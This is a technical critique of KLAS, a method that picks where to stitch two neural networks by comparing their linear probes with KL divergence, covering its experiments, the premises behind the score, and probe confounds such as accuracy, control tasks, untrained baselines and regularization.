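Swin's large gain in area is hard to interpret. If normalized cost runs from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is the average accuracy over all budgets, and two areas cannot differ by more than the largest accuracy difference at any one budget. Sanyal and colleagues report a largest difference on ImageNet of 1.21 percentage points, or 0.0121, yet the areas differ by 0.06. An area of 0.8950 would also imply an average accuracy of 89.5%, while the selected networks averaged 83.76%. Perhaps the two curves cover different ranges of cost, since a curve over a wider range encloses more area at the same accuracy.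 Without the details of the normalization, the 1.21 points are a more reliable measure of the improvement than the area. If that maximum comes from Swin, most of it probably reflects the choice of models, because joining tiny directly to base under SN-Net's layer rule already gained up to 0.9 points.

### How much credit the raw divergence deserves

Sanyal and colleagues also tried simply training the joins with the lowest divergence scores, ignoring the ratio. This did worse than SN-Net on both DeiT and Swin. They attribute the result to the asymmetry of KL divergence and to the difficulty of comparing scores across target blocks. The asymmetry seems a poor explanation, since every score in the table has the source first. The difficulty of comparing scores across target blocks is more plausible, and is the reason for the ratio's denominator.

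But the experiment changed both the score and how joins were selected. The plot labels the simple method "Top 50", which suggests that it took the 50 lowest scores in the whole table, without using cost buckets. If those joins were concentrated in one part of the cost range, the method would have few good options for other budgets, however well the scores predicted accuracy. Taking the join with the lowest raw score in each bucket would show how much the denominator contributes, but the paper does not report that test.

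The paper also does not report a correlation for the raw score. The 0.84 correlation is for the ratio, whose denominator describes only the target, so it does not show how well the divergence between two networks predicts anything by itself. The raw score might predict nearly as well or much worse.

The score's correlation with accuracy loss should also be compared with that of compute alone. In the DeiT results of Pan and colleagues, accuracy rose smoothly as more of the joined network came from the larger model. Across nine networks ordered by increasing compute, it rose at every step except the last, where it fell from 82.0% to 81.9%. Counting the target's blocks might therefore predict accuracy loss quite well. KLAS chooses between joins that use similar compute, so the relevant figure is the correlation within each compute bucket, whereas 0.84 is the correlation across the whole Swin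 family.

### The overlap test and the competing measures

The overlap percentages are probably less precise than they look, because they seem to come from only 18 reference joins. All six match fractions of 18 after rounding. KLAS would have found 16 of the 18 joins, SN-Net 11, direct matching 6, mean squared error 5, cross-entropy 4 and CKA 1, putting KLAS five joins ahead of SN-Net. A larger sample could give the same percentages if all the counts were larger in the same proportion, but 18 is the simplest explanation.

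The reference joins also came from SN-Net's rule for pairing blocks, applied to a pair of models that SN-Net would not have chosen, rather than from an exhaustive search for the best joins. A high overlap therefore shows that KLAS agrees with a depth-based rule in a case where the rule works well. It is unclear how SN-Net could share 61.1% of these joins when it never connects the tiny version to the base version. The small and base versions have the same number of blocks, so perhaps the comparison counted only block positions.

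Some of the competing measures had little chance. As Sanyal and colleagues define it, the cross-entropy baseline is

$$-\sum_x \log P_i^f(x)[y(x)],$$

where $y(x)$ is the correct label. This is the loss of the source's probe, and the target does not appear in it. Every target block gets the same value, so the measure cannot say where to enter the second network. A fairer baseline would be the cross-entropy between the two probe distributions, which differs from their KL divergence only by the entropy of the source's distribution.

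The mean squared error subtracts the target's activations from the source's, entry by entry, which means little for separately trained networks. It is also undefined if the two layers have different widths. Direct matching allows for a linear map between the layers, but its error is not scaled by the size of the target's activations, so target blocks with small activations will tend to look like good matches. These results support preferring KLAS to the baselines as defined, but not to better versions of the same ideas.

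### What shuffled labels can show

Sanyal and colleagues claim that KL divergence captures both representational and functional similarity, and they offer a control experiment as evidence. When they retrained the probes on randomly shuffled labels and recalculated the ratio, its correlation with accuracy loss fell from 0.84 to 0.19. They also added some label information to CKA, which otherwise uses none, by computing it separately within each class and averaging the results. CKA's correlation with accuracy loss rose from 0.28 to 0.51.

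Both results indicate that labels matter, which supports the part of the claim about function, but neither shows that the ratio measures geometry. If the ratio responded to the arrangement of the activations independently of the labels, one might expect much of the correlation to remain after the shuffling.

The control could hardly have detected geometry. Shuffled labels have no connection with the images, so on held-out images a probe can do no better than predict how common each label is, and that prediction is the same for every layer of every network. Such probes differ mostly because of chance patterns in their training data, so one would expect a low correlation whether or not the original score reflected geometry.

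The mathematics of linear probes is also evidence against the claim, because stretching one unit changes a layer's geometry but not an ideal probe's predictions. The score may still correlate with geometry in real networks, but testing that would require comparing scores with a geometric measure across many pairs of layers.

### Why Swin's small version looks so different

The final-layer divergences, on which the choice of models depends, contain a puzzle:

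| Pair | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny and small | 0.000412 | 0.00270 |
| Small and base | 0.000248 | 0.00463 |
| Tiny and base | 0.000562 | 0.000238 |

In DeiT, the two versions furthest apart in size also have the highest divergence. In Swin, the versions furthest apart in size are tiny and base, and their divergence is the lowest. The divergence between small and tiny is 11 times as high, and between small and base it is 19 times as high. It would be surprising if the small version, which is intermediate in size, had learned to classify images in a completely different way from the other two.

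Differences in confidence might explain the order in the Swin column, though this is an inference that Sanyal and colleagues do not test. Suppose all three versions choose the same top label for every image. The tiny and base versions give that label 90%, the small version gives it 60%, and each spreads the remainder evenly over the other labels. The divergence is then zero between tiny and base, 0.23 nats between tiny and small, and 0.31 between small and base. This matches the observed order, even though the versions agree on the most likely label. Rescaling each network's logits to give comparable confidence and then recomputing the divergences would test this explanation.

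Averaging could have a similar effect. A confident disagreement of 4.5 nats on one image in a thousand would add 0.0045 to the average, almost the entire figure for small and base. The median over images, or the average without the most extreme ones, would show whether a few images account for most of the score.

This second explanation assumes that the published figures are true averages in nats. If the software also divided by the number of labels, small and base would be 4.63 nats apart on an average image. Two classifiers that are both usually right would be that far apart only if their confidence differed enormously. Another possible explanation is that the small version was trained or prepared differently.

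The evidence for choosing models this way is thin. Only two of the families had more than two networks to choose from, and Sanyal and colleagues don't fully specify their selection rule. For Swin, they used only the pair with the lowest divergence. For DeiT, they used the two lowest pairs, because the lowest alone, small and base, would have left the smaller budgets uncovered. Using two pairs for Swin would have brought back the small version.

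### The test on language models

For language models, the baseline was *Efficient Stitchable Task Adaptation* (2023), or ESTA, which keeps SN-Net's rules of joining models of neighbouring sizes and putting the smaller one first. Sanyal and colleagues fed the output of the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B into the later layers of the 3B model. ESTA chose where to join them by counting layers, while KLAS used next-token probes and chose the point with the lowest ratio. The researchers then trained each joined model for ten epochs on 60% of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and tested it on the other 40%.

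| Joined model | Method | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion parameters | ESTA | 0.576 | 0.304 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | KLAS | 0.593 | 0.337 |
| 2.7 billion parameters | ESTA | 0.631 | 0.353 |
| 2.6 billion parameters | KLAS | 0.645 | 0.379 |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words an answer shares with reference answers, and ROUGE-2 does the same for pairs of adjacent words. KLAS scored higher in both comparisons with a slightly smaller model, so extra parameters cannot explain its advantage. But the test made only two comparisons, with no repeated runs, and a false answer can score well by sharing most of its words with a true one. The test suggests that the method can work on language models but doesn't show how reliably.

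### Which weights changed during training

Whether any of these results is evidence of compatibility depends on what happened during the 50 epochs of training. Testing for compatibility requires freezing both networks and training only the stitching layer, as Csiszárik and colleagues did.

SN-Net updates all the weights by default, including those of the pretrained networks. Pan and colleagues chose this setting after tests on DeiT, where training only the stitching layers was promising for just some of the joins and updating all the weights improved performance. For Swin, they also updated the original layers, but at a tenth of the stitching layers' learning rate.

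Sanyal and colleagues describe their method as "requiring only stitch-layer finetuning", but they also say that their training settings are identical to SN-Net's, which implies that the original layers changed too. In an experiment on image segmentation (labeling every pixel in an image), they say explicitly that the joined Swin networks were not frozen. KLAS beat SN-Net in this experiment by 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points on the standard accuracy measure.

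If the original layers did change, the probes measured them before the change, but the accuracy figures are for the layers afterwards. A low ratio would then predict that two halves can adapt to each other within 50 epochs. That is useful to somebody building a joined network, but it is a weaker property than compatibility, because the later layers may have learned to use activations that they could not use at first.

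Pan and colleagues' own results show that accuracy alone cannot establish whether pretrained halves are compatible. They also trained some of the joined DeiT designs from random weights for 300 epochs. Three networks that combined tiny and small blocks reached 75.9%, 78.2% and 79.4%, while the same designs built from pretrained halves in SN-Net reached 72.6%, 76.5% and 78.2%. The networks trained from random weights did better even though they had no pretrained halves to be compatible. Pretrained weights were still useful, since SN-Net's joint training failed within ten epochs without them, but they may have helped mainly by providing a good starting point.

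The same setting also weakens KLAS's assumption that a joined network can never be more accurate than its target. One of Pan and colleagues' joined networks, with three small and nine base blocks, reached 82.0%, compared with 81.9% for the base version in the same SN-Net and 81.8% for the base version on its own. The margin is tiny, but the target's accuracy is not a guaranteed upper limit once its layers can change.

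A more direct test would keep both networks frozen, train only the stitching layers, and compare the accuracies with the divergence scores at each level of compute. Some of the frozen DeiT joins worked and others did not, so this test could show whether the score predicts which joins work.

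## The argument from low divergence to compatibility

The experiments with KLAS leave open why a low divergence score should predict a good join at all. Sanyal and colleagues do offer a reason. They describe KL divergence as "measuring both representational and functional similarity", so that a small stitching layer can translate between two layers with a low score and the target's later layers can use the result. Spelled out in full, this inference needs six premises:

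1. Each probe's output reports what its layer holds about the labels.
2. The outputs of the two probes are on one scale.
3. If the outputs are close, the two layers hold the same task-relevant information.
4. A simple map relates any two layers that hold the same relevant information.
5. The target's later layers work on the activations that this map produces.
6. One can rank the scores of different pairs of layers against each other.

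Alain and Bengio support a weaker form of premise 1. A probe measures what a linear readout can extract from a layer, which may hold more information. Premise 2 is the least controversial. Sanyal and colleagues rely on it when they compare probes trained on the same labels, although the probes' training can still affect the values. They assert premises 3 to 5 outright: a low score implies that the source block provides task-relevant information, that a lightweight transformation can map its activations to the target block's, and that the target can then use them with little further training. But they reject premise 6 for raw scores. They write that joins with different target blocks "are not directly comparable", so KLAS uses a ratio instead.

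None of premises 3 to 6 follows from the definitions of a linear probe and KL divergence. Small constructed cases show how they can fail, even when the score is exactly zero.

### Agreement that comes from accuracy alone

Suppose a target layer has two independent units, $a$ and $b$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product. A later layer that multiplies the two units will always be right, but a linear probe can do no better than output the class frequencies, (0.5, 0.5), for every input. This is because each unit is +1 just as often when the product is +1 as when it is −1, so the average activations are the same for both labels.

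Now suppose that the source layer contains only random noise. Its probe also outputs (0.5, 0.5), so the score is zero, but no stitching layer can make the joined network better than chance. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) tested linear probes on a problem equivalent to the two-unit one, with the units embedded in 64 dimensions. The linear probes were 50.1% accurate, while quadratic probes, which can multiply activations together, reached 100%.

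Probes on early blocks, like those in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, can be close to this situation. Two probes this weak may give similar outputs simply because neither can extract much information about the labels.

Near-perfect probes also give similar outputs whatever else their layers contain. If two probes both give the correct label a probability of 99.99% on every image, the KL divergence between them is close to zero unless they divide the remaining 0.01% in extremely different ways. Training both probes on the same labels pushes them towards this kind of agreement, even if one layer encodes only the label and the other also encodes the object's position, colour and surroundings.

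Between these extremes, the score still depends on accuracy. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and two probes with the same accuracy $c$. Their errors are unrelated, and each wrong label is random. Each probe gives its top label probability $c$ and each of the other nine labels probability $r = (1-c)/9$. The KL divergence is zero on images where the top labels match and $(c - r)\ln(c/r)$ on images where they differ.

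| Accuracy of both probes | Images with different top labels | Divergence on those images (nats) | Divergence score (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 90.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 88.9% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 72.2% | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 50.0% | 2.03 | 1.01 |
| 90% | 18.9% | 3.91 | 0.74 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 6.72 | 0.13 |

In every row, the probes share only their accuracy and the correct labels. But somebody looking for low scores would choose the pair with 20% accuracy first, then the pair with 99%, then the pair with 90%.

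This problem is well known in research on comparing classifiers. Klabunde and colleagues note that accuracy, the number of classes and the class distribution all confound measures of output similarity. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the example of two observers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently. They are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of items. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) lists KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the measures that do not adjust for accuracy.

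A difference in accuracy, on the other hand, tends to raise the score. Suppose the source's probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on average and the target's probe gives it 0.5. Since neither merging the wrong labels into one nor averaging the distributions over inputs can increase the KL divergence, the score must be at least

$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.37 \text{ nats},$$

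however much the layers have in common otherwise. So the score partly tracks whether the two probes are equally accurate. Blocks at similar depths tend to have similar probe accuracy, which could by itself largely explain why their scores are generally the lowest.

A fair test would measure how much better the score predicts a join's performance than the gap in probe accuracy does alone, since that gap takes almost no compute to calculate once the probes exist. Sanyal and colleagues did not include the gap among their baselines. One could take joins with similar compute and similar accuracies for both probes, then check whether those with lower scores perform better.

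Another option is to correct the agreement for chance. Error consistency does this for right and wrong answers:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of inputs on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share that independent errors would produce. For two probes with 90% accuracy, $p_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.82. If the observed share is 0.91, then κ is 0.5. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give this number a simple meaning. If one classifier copies some of the other's responses, answers independently the rest of the time and is equally accurate, κ is the share of responses it copies. But they also show that κ is not independent of accuracy. It cannot be high if the accuracies are very different, it is zero if exactly one classifier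 is perfect, and it is undefined if both are.

Goel and colleagues propose a version that uses probabilities, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It starts from the probability that two classifiers would give the same answer if each drew an answer from its own distribution, then corrects for the agreement expected from independent classifiers. With their formula for multiple-choice questions, CAPA is exactly zero for every row of the table above, including the chance-level probes, whose divergence score suggests a perfect match.

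### What a linear probe leaves out

Premise 3 would be doubtful even if accuracy were not a problem, because a probe's output depends on only some directions in its layer's activation space. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. With $k$ classes there are $k-1$ independent differences (for example, each logit minus the last one), and each is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Any change to the activations that preserves these differences also preserves the probe's output distribution. The output of a ten-class probe on a 512-dimensional layer therefore depends on at most 9 directions, and the activations can vary along at least 503 others without changing it.

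For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the limit is 999 directions, which excludes nothing in a layer with 512 channels. But a probe that averages the activations over the image grid still discards spatial information. With a 7 × 7 grid and 512 channels, averaging reduces 25,088 activations per image to 512. Swapping the activations at two positions does not change these averages, although the target's later layers may depend on where each feature is.

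For a given family of linear probes, Lee and Kondor define the probe-invisible subspace $K$ as the directions along which activations can change without affecting any of the probes. If $H$ is the space of all possible activations, their probe-visible quotient $H/K$ treats activations that differ only along $K$ as the same point.

For example, take a layer with two units, $h = (h_1, h_2)$, and a two-label probe whose logits differ by $h_1 + h_2$. The activations (3, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 3) all produce a difference of 3, so they give the same probe distribution. The invisible subspace is the line of points $(t, -t)$. The quotient has one dimension, and its coordinate is $h_1 + h_2$.

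Suppose a second network has a layer $g = (g_1, g_2)$ and a probe whose logits differ by $2g_1$. If $h_1 + h_2 = 2g_1$ for every input, the two probe distributions are identical and the score is zero. The simple rule $g_1 = (h_1 + h_2)/2$ then relates the visible parts of the layers. But the score gives no information about $h_1 - h_2$, which might depend on the size of the object, or about $g_2$, which might depend on the brightness of the image.

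Lee and Kondor prove a general theorem about when two networks share a probe-visible quotient. The theorem assumes that the two networks' families of probes compute exactly the same set of functions of the input, and that no probe with nonzero weights outputs zero for every input. Under these conditions, an invertible linear map connects the two quotients and takes the visible part of each input's activations in one network to the visible part in the other. The proof describes each point in a quotient by the values that the shared functions take there, so both quotients are copies of the same space.

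If the divergence score is zero on every possible input, the two probes have the same logit differences everywhere and therefore compute the same functions. The theorem then applies, once a constant unit is added to each layer to account for the probes' biases. A zero score can thus establish a limited form of premise 4, in which a simple map relates the visible parts of the two layers. Even this limited form is trivial for two chance-level probes, because their best weights are zero, which makes every direction invisible and leaves no information about the input in the shared space.

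Since real scores are not zero, the approximate version of the theorem is more relevant. It bounds the error of the best linear map between the visible parts by $\delta/\sigma$, where $\delta$ is the mismatch between the two networks' probe scores after the best linear adjustment and $\sigma$ is the smallest nonzero singular value of the source probes' weight matrix. This singular value is small when some visible direction barely affects the probes. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and $\sigma$ is 0.05, the bound is 2. The mismatch is also measured on raw scores, which for a softmax probe are the logits, and two probes can have very different logits even when their KL divergence is small.

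### Which maps count as simple

Premise 4 concerns everything relevant in the two layers, not just the visible parts, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies which maps count as simple. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that anyone who claims two representations are the same must state which transformations they treat as only changing the description. If these are only rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform rescaling, equivalent layers have the same angles between activations, and a geometric measure such as CKA is appropriate. If they include every invertible affine map, layers with very different geometry can be equivalent.

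Sanyal and colleagues define representational similarity as an alignment of geometric structures, but their stitching layer can be any affine map. An affine relation between the representations would therefore be enough for a join, even without the geometric similarity that they infer from a low score.

Allowing more maps also makes the claim easier to satisfy by accident. Yao and colleagues warn that, if any invertible linear map is allowed, convergence between representations becomes nearly trivial when full-rank layers have at least as many units as there are inputs, a case Kornblith and colleagues identified. A map is informative only if it works on held-out inputs.

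Lee and Kondor prove a strong form of premise 4 for the final hidden layer. If two networks have final hidden layers of the same width and give identical output scores, an invertible affine map relates those layers, provided that the activations and the output weights span all the dimensions. The proof doesn't cover a typical ten-class network, because ten rows of output weights cannot span a 512-dimensional layer. It also doesn't cover earlier layers, where the remaining computation is nonlinear. Lee and Kondor leave the extension to those layers for future work.

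### What the target's later layers use

Premise 5 can fail even when the probes are well above chance and far from perfect. In one example, the target layer has the same units $a$ and $b$ as before, whose product is the label, and a third unit, $u$, which equals the label on 80% of inputs. The source layer contains the same $u$ and otherwise only noise. Neither $a$ nor $b$ helps a linear probe, so both probes rely on $u$ and give a probability of 0.8 to the label it indicates, which makes the score zero. The target network multiplies $a$ and $b$ and is right every time, but the joined network cannot exceed 80% accuracy because the source layer does not contain $a$ or $b$.

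A high score does not rule out compatibility either. Suppose the target layer contains only $a$ and $b$, while the source layer already holds the label $y$, written as +1 or −1. The target's probe outputs (0.5, 0.5). If the source's probe assigns the correct label probability 0.99, the score is 0.64 nats, close to the maximum of ln 2 for this target. Yet a stitching layer can map $y$ to the pair $(y, 1)$, which the target's later layers multiply to get $y$, so the joined network is always right.

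These are toy networks, but there is evidence that trained networks also rely on directions that a particular probe doesn't use. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the direction a probe used, Jiang trained a new probe on the remaining activations, and it was as accurate as the original. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after the deletion in one transformer layer, and it went from 0.987 to 0.988 in a layer of Mamba, a different kind of sequence model. New probes still recovered the label when Jiang deleted every direction the original probe used.

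Jiang explains this with a layer $h = (y, y)$ that contains the label twice. A probe may use the first copy while the later layers use the second, and the probe's weights do not show which copy the network uses. To measure how much the models depended on all the copies together, Jiang removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

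Duplicate copies of the label in the target need not prevent a successful join, because a stitching layer can write the source's single copy into both places. It is a more serious problem if the target's later layers need information that the source doesn't have, as in the case with 80% accuracy. Probe distributions can match in both situations, so a match doesn't show which one is present.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the features a probe uses to separate true statements from false ones with the features that affect the True/False answers of the language model itself, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The 16,384 features came from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a combination of a few learned directions. Only 12 of the 100 features most aligned with the probe's weights were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most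 sensitive. Chance would produce an overlap of less than one feature, so the two lists are related, but only weakly.

When they then removed 16 features that were important to both the probe and the model, 13% of the answers changed, compared with 6% for the same number of features important only to the probe and 1% for random features. The difference was smaller when they chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half, with 12.2% of answers changing for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones. The probe's direction as a whole does affect the model's answers, so the probe is detecting something relevant, but its weights are a poor guide to which features the model uses.

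### The case for using the score anyway

The best defence of the argument is that the ignored directions may not matter. If the target's later layers need only label information, a stitching layer can supply it and fill the other directions with typical values.

Some evidence from late layers supports this. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) tracked the numerical rank of each layer's representation, roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary appreciably, while a VGG-19 network learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. In the deeper layers, the rank fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps, which suggests that these layers keep only what the task requires. If a layer's activations vary in only about ten directions, a ten-class probe with nine visible directions may miss very little.

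The defence is weaker for earlier layers, where the network has not yet combined many of its features into evidence for a class. It is most convincing at later layers, but it is also least useful there, because the source has already reduced the image to little more than its label and the target's remaining layers have little left to contribute. A successful join at that point is therefore weak evidence that the networks are compatible at earlier stages.

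One can also defend the score as a way to screen candidates that takes little compute. KLAS trains the joins it selects, so a bad selection wastes some training but is detected. Premises 3 to 5 therefore needn't hold for every pair of layers with a low score, as long as lower scores go with better joins often enough to improve on other ways of choosing candidates. Developers joining two good networks from the same family are unlikely to encounter a target that multiplies two units paired with a source full of noise, though such a pair is easy to construct. Networks with similar designs and training data may learn many of the same features, and similar probe outputs could then indicate a broader similarity that the probes do not measure directly. This has to be checked on networks that people actually train, because it does not follow from the definition of the score.

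A screen still depends on premise 6, the assumption that one can rank the scores. Comparing only joins with the same target block makes this assumption more plausible, because the target's probe is then the same for every candidate. But the ranking may favour source blocks whose probes are about as accurate as the target's, and the denominator in KLAS cannot correct for this. If the gap in probe accuracy ranks these joins just as well, a developer could use that gap instead of the KL divergence.

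## Whether the score measures the networks or the probes

The divergence score compares two networks only through their probes. Each probe is a small model whose probabilities can depend on its own training data, stopping point and regularization penalties. Premise 1, that each probe's output reflects the label information in its layer, fails if we credit the network with something the probe computed. Premise 2, that both probes' outputs are on the same scale, fails if one probe gives more extreme probabilities than the other for the same evidence.

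### Control tasks

The best-known test of how much a probe learns for itself comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word of a text with one of 45 parts of speech. They also trained probes on a control task, which gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

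| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units memorized random tags almost as well as it learned real ones, so its high accuracy is poor evidence that ELMo represents grammar. The linear probe was nearly as accurate on the real tags and far more selective, which supports using linear probes for the divergence score, although it still got 71.2% of the random tags right.

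Memorization also distorts comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe is more accurate on the first layer because it can identify the word more easily there. They also tested an untrained recurrent network that took ELMo's word embeddings as input. This network had learned nothing from context, but a linear probe on it was still 96.3% accurate, with a selectivity of 20.6. The probes on this network and on ELMo's second layer must agree on at least 92.9% of words because their error rates add up to 7.1%, but this agreement is little evidence of what ELMo learned from context.

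Control tasks have problems too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. That gap, the probe's selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments indicated that the probe was the best. Researchers still use selectivity, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy.

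For language models, one could give every token in the vocabulary a random label and train probes to predict the current token's label. If two layers also have a low divergence score on this task, their low score for next-token prediction may come partly from both layers preserving which token they received. This test is hard to apply to photographs, because every held-out photograph is new, whereas held-out text repeats words from the training text. The shuffled labels in the KLAS experiments were therefore not an equivalent test.

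### Untrained networks

A probe can also succeed because a large collection of random features is useful in itself. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, adapt a classical theorem to make this precise. Suppose that a layer consists of $d$ random features of the input, each no larger than $K$ in absolute value, and that one wants to read $k$ quantities from it. If those quantities are smooth enough, with a complexity of at most $R$, then a linear readout with a total mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$ exists with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

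$$d \geq \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

In the proof, each quantity is a weighted average over infinitely many random features. A layer with $d$ features approximates that average from a finite sample, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. In a simulation, a linear probe on an untrained network recovered two quantities almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide.

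The theorem concerns one network, but the same reasoning applies to a pair. As two untrained networks of the same design get wider, the similarities they compute between inputs converge to the same values. If a probe is trained with a standard penalty on its squared weights, its predictions depend on the activations only through those similarities. Two such probes, one on each network, can therefore be accurate and agree closely even though neither network has learned anything.

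The performance of real untrained networks depends heavily on the task. Kutluozen and colleagues generated drawings of people and animals and trained probes to recover 12 position coordinates. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. Probes scored 0.93 on a trained ResNet-50, 0.95 on an untrained one, and 0.995 on the raw pixels of a shrunken image. But on photographs of faces with 40 labelled attributes, probes scored 0.39 on a trained vision transformer called DINOv3 and only 0.07 on its untrained counterpart. ImageNet classification is probably closer to the face task, since Alain and Bengio's probe on raw ImageNet pixels was wrong 99% of the time.

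To find out whether a layer is organized around the quantities a probe can read, Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further measurements. Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the quantities. If two units carry the quantities and 98 unrelated units vary just as much, an ordinary probe can be perfect while reverse predictivity is only 0.02. Spectral concentration measures how far the directions in which the layer varies most are linear functions of the quantities. The third test trains a probe on drawings in one style and applies it to another. The results for DINOv3 on the drawings were:

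| Measurement | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe, R² | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after a change of style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The ordinary probe greatly understates the difference between the two networks, but the new measurements can also mislead. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse predictivity of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09. Simple images vary mostly in the measured factors, and so do the activations of an untrained network if they stay close to its input. The new measurements also test whether the quantities account for most of a layer's variance. Networks can be compatible even if they don't, because a stitching layer can amplify a direction with little variance.

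The simplest use of an untrained network is as a baseline for the divergence score. The experimenter replaces the source with an untrained network of the same design, trains its probes in the same way and recalculates the scores. If the trained source scores no lower than the untrained one for the same target block, its low score isn't evidence that training made the layers alike. The probes' accuracies should appear next to the scores, because two probes at chance also agree and so produce a low score.

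A linear probe can also miss information that a layer holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes were 62–75% accurate at distinguishing black pieces from white, but reached 99% when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece". Both sets of labels describe the same board, since the player to move determines which colour is "mine". Two networks that both track the board could therefore get a high divergence score if only one represents it in terms that suit the chosen labels.

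### More dimensions than training inputs

A linear probe can usually fit any labels if the layer it is trained on has at least as many dimensions as there are training inputs. Alain and Bengio warn that the probe's measurements are then "entirely meaningless".

The effect on the predicted probabilities is worse than the effect on accuracy. Once the probe classifies every training input correctly, doubling all its weights makes each of those predictions more confident and lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. No finite set of weights minimizes the loss, so the probe's confidence keeps growing as training continues.

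That confidence carries over to held-out inputs, where it may be misplaced. Suppose there are two labels, and a probe gives the wrong one a logit that is higher by 1. The correct label then gets a probability of 27%. If further training multiplies the probe's weights by ten, the gap becomes 10 and the probability falls to 0.005%. Now suppose a second probe, on another network, gives the correct label the higher logit for the same image. If the gap is $m$ in both probes, the KL divergence between them is $m \tanh(m/2)$, which is 0.46 nats for a gap of 1 and 10.0 for a gap of 10. The score becomes more than 20 times as high, even though neither probe's predicted label has changed.

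Pooling reduces this danger for image networks. After pooling, a layer with 1,024 channels has 1,024 dimensions, far fewer than ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images. Without pooling, the same layer with a 7 × 7 grid has 50,176 dimensions, slightly more than CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images. Easy classes can be perfectly separable even with far fewer dimensions than inputs, so the probe's training accuracy is worth checking in any case.

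### Penalties and early stopping

The usual remedies for overfitting are weight decay, which penalizes large weights, and early stopping. Both break the invariance that makes linear probes suitable for comparing networks. Without them, replacing a layer's activations $h$ with $Ah$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix, leaves the best predictions unchanged, because a probe with weights $WA^{-1}$ on $Ah$ gives the same output as a probe with weights $W$ on $h$.

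Weight decay adds $\lambda\|W\|^2$ to the loss on the old layer and $\lambda\|WA^{-1}\|^2$ on the new one. The two penalties generally differ unless $A$ is a rotation or reflection, so the best predictions for the two layers are no longer the same.

A layer with one unit shows the size of the effect. Suppose the unit is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its sign matches the label on 90% of inputs. The two logits differ by $wh$, where $h$ is the unit's value and $w$ is the only weight. Without a penalty, the best probe gives the label indicated by the sign a probability of 0.90. Adding a penalty of $0.05w^2$ to the loss lowers this to 0.776. If the unit's values are ten times larger, the same logits take a tenth of the weight and incur a hundredth of the penalty, so the probability rises to 0.898. The divergence from the first penalized probe to the second is 0.063 nats, even though the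 two layers differ only in scale.

Early stopping causes the same problem. With plain gradient descent, multiplying a unit's activations by ten initially makes each training step change the logits a hundred times as much, so the probe on the larger unit is much closer to convergence when training stops.

The experiments of Kutluozen and colleagues show how large the effect can be. Their untrained networks produced features with 14 to 29 times less total variance than the trained ones. With the same fixed penalty for both, R² on the drawings was 0.33 for the untrained DINOv3 and 0.88 for the trained one. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation instead, the scores rose to 0.66 and 0.91. More than half of the apparent gap between the networks therefore came from the fixed penalty.

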